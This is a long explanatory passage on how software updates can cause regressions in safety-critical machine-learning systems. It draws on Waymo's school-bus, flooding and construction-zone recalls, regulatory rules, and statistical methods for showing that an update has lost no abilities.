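Earlier versions may also have broken the law around school buses. Waymo's engineers were investigating "increased rates" of passing a bus with its stop arm out, which suggests that it had happened before, though less often. Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the Austin school district's count began with the first week of classes in August, before Waymo had deployed the release broadly, but this doesn't prove that any of the violations took place before mid-September. Running both releases through the same recorded encounters would provide the best evidence, but Waymo's report describes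 no such test.

#### What caused the regression

Waymo does not mention retraining or forgetting in its report. A change to "the method for predicting" what others intend could mean that Waymo retrained a network, redesigned it or changed ordinary code. Laboratory experiments show that motion-prediction networks can forget one kind of junction while learning another, so forgetting is possible here. But nothing Waymo has disclosed shows that its prediction network lost an ability.

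The explanation suggests instead that two parts of the system worked badly together. The predictions might have become more accurate on average and still triggered the older feature at the wrong moment. Engineers could have missed the fault if they tested only the prediction network, even with a perfect record of its earlier abilities. They would have had to test the whole system in front of a stopped school bus to find it.

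The fault also involved two goals in Waymo's release criteria, obeying traffic law and not holding up other vehicles. In front of a school bus, a car should wait however long the delay, and Waymo's correction gave waiting priority there. The company had published its release guidelines in May 2025, three months before the faulty release. It says it applies the same analysis to safety-relevant updates as to a first deployment, so a version with this fault apparently passed the review.

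### Whether the school-bus correction worked

The correction did not end the violations. In a letter that NHTSA placed in its investigation file, the Austin school district counted 19 violations during the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Waymo only began installing the correction that day and didn't finish until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

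That can't explain the later violations. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, the latest on 12 January. Education Week (2026) reported that both Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, described the January event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

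Based on these preliminary findings, the car didn't repeat the fault that Waymo had described in its recall. It waited until a person gave it bad information. But its query also shows that the system couldn't confidently identify what it had detected, or at least wasn't designed to decide alone. The case counts against Waymo's service as a whole, but it is weak evidence about whether the November correction fixed the original fault. Talk1370 reported that the NTSB later added another Austin incident, on 25 March, to its investigation.

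On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified occurred after Waymo said it had finished installing the remedy. The agency will also investigate what caused the incidents.

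Most of the incidents came after the correction, but that doesn't mean the cars got worse, because the later period was longer. The faulty release was in broad use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it. The agency also withheld the total number of incidents from its public summary, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate for either period. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and police don't issue a citation for every violation.

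Waymo may still be safer than human drivers overall. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer cited a twelvefold lower rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But a new fault near school buses could easily go unnoticed in an average over all driving.

### Two recalls in 2026 with no known starting point

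Waymo issued two more recalls in 2026 over unusual road conditions. On 20 April, one of its cars, with nobody inside, reached a flooded section of road where the speed limit was 40 miles per hour. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In May, the company was still working on a permanent remedy.

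The other recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), concerned construction zones on freeways. On six occasions in April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway entry ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put better information about closures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

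| Recall | Did the fault begin with an update? | Cause the company gave | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, false braking (2021) | Yes | Two chips lost contact | Cancelled or reversed the update, switched off some features |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Yes, according to Waymo | A new prediction method set off an existing feature | Corrected the software |
| Waymo, flooded roads (2026) | Not stated | Not stated | Restricted where and when the cars drove |
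| Waymo, construction zones (2026) | Not stated | The cars gave other hazards priority, failed to recognise the zone, or both | Restricted freeway driving |

For both 2026 recalls, Waymo listed the affected software as going back to March 2022 and named no release that introduced the problem. The cars may never have handled these situations reliably. If so, the failures were not regressions, and forgetting did not cause them. A car failing to recognise a construction zone resembles a fine-tuned model no longer mentioning rare objects, but that isn't evidence that the two have the same cause.

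A rollback helps only if an earlier version handled the situation better. Waymo had no obvious version to return to for the floods and construction zones, so it kept its cars away from the danger. By Waymo's account, an earlier version did not have the school-bus fault, but the company chose to correct the new release and did not explain why in its report. Going back would also have removed any improvements in the August release.

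None of the four recall reports mentions catastrophic forgetting or gives enough detail about how the company produced the new version for readers to attribute a regression to training. Waymo left the form's section for the cause blank in all three of its reports, though its descriptions of the faults include some explanation.

### What UN rules require of an update

UN Regulation No. 156, which many countries outside the United States apply, requires vehicle makers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the maker has to assess and record whether it could affect systems that a government authority has approved, or other functions needed for safe driving. If the update affects the approval, the maker has to go back to the authority.

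The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to restore its earlier software or enter a safe state if an update fails or stops partway. This wouldn't help with a version that installs correctly but drives worse, as Tesla's 10.3 did. Makers must look for unintended effects, but they largely decide how, and the regulation doesn't require a test showing that the new version does everything as well as the old one did.

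The UN has also developed a regulation for automated driving systems. The draft prepared for a vote in June 2026 combines a safety case, tests, and monitoring on the road with an audit of how the maker manages safety. A maker could meet requirements like these by showing that a new version is safe enough, without showing that it has kept every ability of the previous one.

### Self-certification and recalls in the United States

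In the US, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The government does not approve cars before they go on sale, but NHTSA can investigate them later. The standards contain no general test of whether a driverless car handles traffic competently. In the Tesla and Waymo recall reports, the space for naming a violated standard is blank or marked "not reported", because the companies reported safety defects instead.

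A software correction can count as a recall even when owners don't have to take their cars to a workshop. On 12 October 2021, NHTSA (2021) wrote to remind Tesla that a manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The letter concerned an earlier update, which Tesla had sent out in September to help its cars detect emergency vehicle lights in the dark. Two weeks after the letter, Tesla declared the recall of version 10.3.

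No US rule requires a maker to prove, before releasing an update, that the software has kept its earlier abilities. Medical device makers that use a change plan must pass tests the FDA accepted in advance, but carmakers have no equivalent obligation. The recall process also tends to begin after the corrected software is in vehicles. Tesla started installing its corrected version a day before it declared a recall. Waymo finished installing its school-bus correction on 17 November and filed its report on 10 December.

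The maker does have to describe what it changed to remove the known fault. After the flooding recall, NHTSA wrote to Waymo that its report lacked this description and asked for an amended one. The description need not include evidence that the corrected version can still do everything else the earlier one could, so the agency may not learn that an ability has been lost until cars on the road need it.

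## How much testing shows that an update has lost nothing important

A maker checking an update for lost abilities before release has to rely largely on evidence about the version being replaced. A safety case draws on test results, records of use and assumptions about where the product will operate, and many of those results apply to only one set of weights. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that retraining may invalidate the safety case, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the training data will affect a model. *Certified Control* (2021), a paper on the design of self-driving cars, takes the strict view that road statistics lose their validity as soon as anyone changes the code.

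After an update, tests of the brakes or the scanner still apply if the maker has not changed that hardware, and the maker can reuse its labelled test cases. But the old model's scores and safety record count toward the new version only if there is good reason to think the new version is no worse, which is harder to assume when the update may have caused forgetting.

### Miles without a failure

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

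(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A model that finds a disease in all 100 test patients who have it could still miss up to about 3% of such patients in use.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a maker would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires about 96 deaths.

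Fleets have grown since then. In autumn 2025, Waymo's system was driving two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. All of those miles would have to come from the same version, or from versions that Waymo could show were equally safe.

The same formula shows how long a staged release must last to reveal a rare fault. Waymo's school-bus fault led to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. For a 95% chance of at least one citation, the cars would have to drive three times as far, or 3.6 million miles. The whole fleet would cover that distance in less than two weeks, but a first stage with 5% of the fleet would need 36 weeks. Close monitoring could reveal the fault sooner, because the police don't see every violation.

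### Cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity

Diagnostic models fail much more often than cars kill people, so testing them takes fewer trials. The difficulty is finding enough patients with the disease. Suppose an update lowers a model's sensitivity from 90% to 85%. The maker uses a one-sided test with a 5% error rate and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Approximately,

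cases needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × *V* / (size of the fall)²

The 1.645 comes from the error rate and the 0.842 from the power. *V* measures how much chance variation the comparison contains.

If each version reads different cases, *V* is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.2175. The test then needs 6.18 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 540 patients with the disease for each version.

If both versions are tested on the same cases, only the cases where one is right and the other is wrong add variation. Suppose the update gets 7% of the cases wrong that the old version got right, and 2% right that the old version got wrong, for the same net fall of 5 points. Then *V* is 0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05² = 0.0875, and about 220 cases are enough. More are needed if the update changes more answers in both directions.

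| Test | Patients with the disease | Unselected patients, if 1 in 1,000 has it |
|---|---|---|
| Different cases for each version | 540 per version | 540,000 per version |
| Same cases, 7% lost and 2% gained | 220 | 220,000 |
| Same cases, 9% lost and 4% gained | 320 | 320,000 |

A hospital group that takes 100,000 X-rays a year would need more than five years to see 540 patients with a finding this rare, and it might replace its scanners in that time.

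Detecting a smaller loss takes far more cases. To detect a fall from 90% to 89%, the maker would need about 11,600 patients with the disease for each version. Testing many findings also takes more cases. A maker that tests 20 findings independently at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, even when the update has harmed none of them. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests keeps false alarms rare, but it raises the number of cases needed for each finding from 220 to more than 460.

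Failing to detect a loss doesn't show that there isn't one. A test with 80% power misses one in five real losses of the size it was designed to find, and a smaller test misses more. To show that an update has lost less than 5 points, the maker needs a non-inferiority test, which takes about 220 cases if the two versions are equally good and disagree on 9% of cases.

### Curated cases, paired tests and silent running

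Makers can collect rare cases on purpose instead of waiting for 540,000 patients. A few specialist hospitals may hold hundreds of scans of a disease that an ordinary hospital sees twice a year. Driving companies can build a library of recorded or simulated scenes with overturned trucks and animals on the road.

The collected cases may be easier or harder than those the product will be used on. Specialist hospitals, for example, tend to see advanced disease, so a model could do well on their scans even if it has lost the ability to recognise early signs. A test set of only sick patients also can't show whether false alarms have increased. Among 100,000 patients, of whom 100 have the disease, a fall of 5 percentage points in sensitivity means five more missed patients, while a fall of 1 percentage point in specificity means about 1,000 more false alarms.

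A paired test needs fewer cases, and it also identifies each answer that was right before the update and wrong after it, so experts can judge how serious each error is. To run one, the maker must keep the old version working, along with any software it depends on. Paired testing can't make up for poorly chosen cases, and the maker still has to refresh a test set it uses often.

A third method is to run the new version silently beside the old one, which engineers often call shadow mode. In a hospital, both versions receive every scan, but doctors see only the old version's answers, while the software stores the new version's for comparison. This tests the update on current patients and equipment without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

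Silent running works well for finding regressions because the two versions disagree on every regression, so experts can ignore the scans on which they agree. In the example with 100,000 patients, the versions disagree on nine of the 100 who have the disease. If they also disagree on 3% of the healthy patients, experts still have to review about 3,000 scans to find the seven diagnoses that the update lost. For some of those patients, the correct diagnosis may not be clear until a biopsy or a later scan.

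In a car, the new version can plan a path while the old one drives. Engineers can then look for moments when the old version braked and the new one would not have. As with replayed recordings, though, they can't see how other road users would have reacted to the new version. This method also tests the new version only in situations that the old version's driving leads to. If the new version would have entered a junction faster, the test doesn't show what would have happened next. Running two large models at once may also be too much for a car's computer.

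Nor can silent running show how radiologists would respond to the new version, because they never see its answers.

### Abilities that are on nobody's list

All three methods test only situations that somebody collected or that happened to occur, so none of them covers every ability that a foundation model gained in pre-training. This problem is more basic than a shortage of cases, because a sample size can be calculated only for an ability that somebody thought to test.

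Even a long driving record can provide little evidence about how cars handle any one rare situation. If a situation arises once in 10 million miles, a fleet would meet it about 27 times in 275 million miles. Even if the cars handled it correctly every time, their true failure rate in that situation could still be about one in ten. If there were 1,000 different situations, each equally rare, the fleet would meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, but it would still meet each particular one only about 27 times.

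In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman uses the term "risk hot spots" for patterns of harm that an average can hide. He imagines a country in which self-driving cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but everyone still killed is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone. He doesn't expect this to happen, but the example shows why a lower average is only one of his requirements, which also include limits on the risk to vulnerable groups.

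Makers can look for a wider range of losses by comparing the model before and after the update on a very large, varied collection of unlabelled images or text. Experts need to examine only the cases where the two versions differ, so nobody has to supply correct answers in advance. Kalajdzievski's measure of forgetting works in a similar way. Such a comparison could reveal a loss that nobody had thought to look for, if the collection contains suitable examples, but it would also flag many harmless changes. For a driving model, the collection should include ordinary photographs as well as driving data.

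### How much a safe record says about the future

Nobody can test everything again after each update, so researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence a system's past record supports. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) ask how likely a system is to get through a stated future period without a mishap. Answering this takes less evidence than determining whether the system's death rate is below that of human drivers.

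Their calculation starts with a prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, based on how its makers built and checked it. It assumes that a faulty system would fail at whichever rate gives the most pessimistic forecast, so nobody has to guess that rate.

Suppose the prior probability is 90%, and a fleet of constant size has driven for a year without a mishap. The most pessimistic assumption about the next five years is that a faulty system had about a 70% chance of getting through the first. A system that failed more often would probably have had a mishap already, while one that failed less often would pose less risk later. The forecast then takes three steps:

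1. After the safe year, the probability that the system is faultless rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.70), or about 0.93.
2. A faulty system would get through five more years with probability 0.70⁵, or about 0.17.
3. The total probability of five years without a mishap is 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.17, or about 0.94.

One safe year supports about 94% confidence that the next five will also be safe, but most of that confidence existed before that year began. If the fleet grows at a steady rate, later years contain more driving, so a similar record supports confidence in only about the next year and a half.

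The method assumes that the chance of a mishap is the same on every trip, that mishaps are independent, and that future trips will resemble past ones. The argument also no longer holds after a single mishap. A 90% chance of having no faults may be plausible for a simple safety system on a truck in a mine, but Bishop and colleagues don't expect it for cars that rely on machine learning in public traffic. For those cars, they suggest starting instead from confidence that the failure rate is very low.

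For cars that receive frequent updates, the calculation applies only between one update and the next, unless the maker can show that its changes don't reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues warn against assuming this even for repairs, because attempts to remove faults from a machine-learning system might only make its failure rate rise and fall without lasting improvement.

A carmaker with prior confidence in its cars' safety can also need fewer test miles than Kalra and Paddock calculated. Bishop and colleagues report that a maker with 90% prior confidence that its cars are 100 times safer than the target would need 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. After retraining, the maker would have to justify that 90% confidence again.

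### Carrying confidence from the old version to the new one

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) deals with the update itself. Its calculation combines the safe trips made by the old and new versions with a judgement of how likely the new version is to be at least as safe as the old one. Like the previous method, it gives the most pessimistic result that fits these inputs.

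Earlier research on this approach had found that, oddly, more safe driving by the old version lowered confidence in the new one after a certain point. The cause was a seemingly harmless assumption, such as that the new version is 90% likely to be at least as safe as the old one. This figure is an average over every level of safety the old version might have, so the 10% of doubt can fall mainly on cases where the old version is extremely safe and therefore hard to match. As safe trips accumulate, those cases become more likely, and the doubt grows.

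The remedy is a stronger assumption called "unconditional improvement": the new version is 90% likely to be at least as safe, however safe the old one turns out to be. More safe driving by the old version then never reduces confidence in the new one, but its benefit levels off. With an unlimited safe record for the old version and *n* safe trips by the new one, the guaranteed confidence that the new version meets its target is

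*φ* × (1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [ *φ* × (1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *φ*) × (1 − *p*)ⁿ ]

Here *φ* is the confidence that the update did no harm, *p* is the highest acceptable failure rate, and *ε* is a stricter rate that the maker has some prior reason to believe both versions meet. If *φ* = 0.9, *p* = 1 in 1,000 trips and *ε* = 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 90% before the new version has made any trips and about 96% after 1,000 safe trips.

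For an untested update, *n* = 0 and the formula reduces to *φ*, the maker's existing confidence that the update did no harm. However long the old version drove safely, its record can't guarantee more confidence in the update than that. If the update could cause forgetting, *φ* itself is in dispute.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give an example in which unconditional improvement is easy to defend. If engineers add an independent safety monitor that can only stop the vehicle from doing something dangerous, the new system should fail only where the old one already did. Fine-tuning does not guarantee this, because it can make a model fail where it previously succeeded.

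Few makers have a long enough history of updates to estimate *φ* from it. Even if none of a maker's last 20 updates did any harm, up to one update in seven could still be harmful, according to the calculation used for failure-free miles. That assumes the maker would have noticed any harm and that the next update resembles the earlier ones.

More recent research shows that old test evidence may count for little in new conditions, even if the model has not changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider one car in one city, first in winter and then in summer. Dangerous conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so the car should be at least as safe in summer. Yet in their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. They criticise the common practice of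 reusing all the old evidence or none of it. Their method counts part of the old evidence, but they leave software updates to future work.

### What safety standards and methods require after retraining

Developers use the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to build a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method covers the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. Picardi and colleagues, who include some of AMLAS's creators, report that current practice after retraining is to repeat the whole process and write a new safety case.

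They consider this too costly and propose "transfer assurance", in which the developer reassesses only the parts of the case that a change affects:

1. When developers build the first version, they also create monitors for the assumptions in its safety case. If they trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for instance, a monitor could check for children's voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or developers want to improve the model, experts assess which parts of the safety case the change affects.
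3. The developers retrain the model if necessary, repeat the relevant parts of AMLAS, and update the monitors.

Developers should at least retest the complete system after an update, even if they froze parts of the model, because the path-planner experiments showed that such designs can still forget. Picardi and colleagues suggest that developers may not need to reassess the frozen parts, but acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn in increments.

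Another standard, UL 4600, covers the safety of autonomous products, including cars. According to Bishop and colleagues, makers following it keep updating the safety case after release with evidence from operation. This helps when experience contradicts an assumption, but makers still have to decide how much of the old version's experience to count after retraining.

The international specification ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, includes sections on a life cycle for AI safety, iterative development and assurance arguments. Slides by the software company Jama Software (2025) also list a separate clause on measures during operation. But the specification sets no general standard of proof. According to a passage quoted by Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are "not possible", so the document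 gives principles for an argument specific to each project. A carmaker therefore has to justify its own choice of how many cases to test after retraining and how large a loss to accept.

### The dispute over frequent updates

Engineers traditionally avoid changing the critical parts of a safety-critical system, because each change undermines the confidence they gained from expensive testing. Koopman similarly argues that any software update to a self-driving car can make predictions based on past crashes less reliable, even if the fleet has so far been safer than human drivers.

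How far a fleet must drive to check an update depends on the kind of harm being measured. Suppose a company replaces its software every six weeks and its fleet drives two million miles a week. Each version then drives 12 million miles. Even if no one died, those miles alone could show only that the death rate is below about 25 per 100 million miles, or 23 times the human rate. Injuries are much more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles for human drivers. About 4 million miles without an injury, or two weeks of driving, would show that a version does no worse. Frequent updates therefore leave time to check each version for common kinds of harm, but not for the rarest and most serious.

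One reason to update a model is that its old safety case can fail even if the model stays the same. Picardi and colleagues note that a safety case's assumptions may turn out to be wrong or become wrong as the environment changes. The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, says in its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* that medical AI is likely to need fairly frequent updates, which may include retraining, and that these may affect other parts of the system. A locked model also keeps its known faults. If Waymo had waited for 275 million miles of evidence before correcting its school-bus fault, its cars would have kept passing stopped buses for years.

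Picardi and colleagues want reassessment to be proportional to the size of the change. That would make frequent updates practical, but the size of a change to a neural network is hard to judge. They acknowledge that small changes in data can have unpredictable effects. Changing a few training examples may seem minor to the engineer but still remove a model's ability to recognise something rare.

Whether an update is worth the risk depends largely on its purpose. Suppose a known fault causes ten dangerous events a week, and there is a 10% chance that the correction will introduce a new fault that is just as bad. Releasing the correction reduces the expected number of events from ten a week to one. The same 10% risk would be hard to justify for a retrained model that only raises an average score by half a point. Makers could therefore release urgent corrections without other changes, and save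 general retraining for less frequent releases with fuller tests. The calculation also depends on how quickly anyone would notice the new fault. If the update made a car more likely to hit a kind of obstacle it meets once a year, the harm could continue through many later versions.

Sometimes a maker can respond to a fault without changing the model. Picardi and colleagues suggest restricting where or how the system operates, as Waymo did after its cars drove into floodwater and construction zones. A hospital could stop using a model for one group of patients. The evidence about the remaining uses stays valid because the weights haven't changed. The drawback is that passengers lose some routes, and doctors have to read the excluded patients' scans without the model's help.
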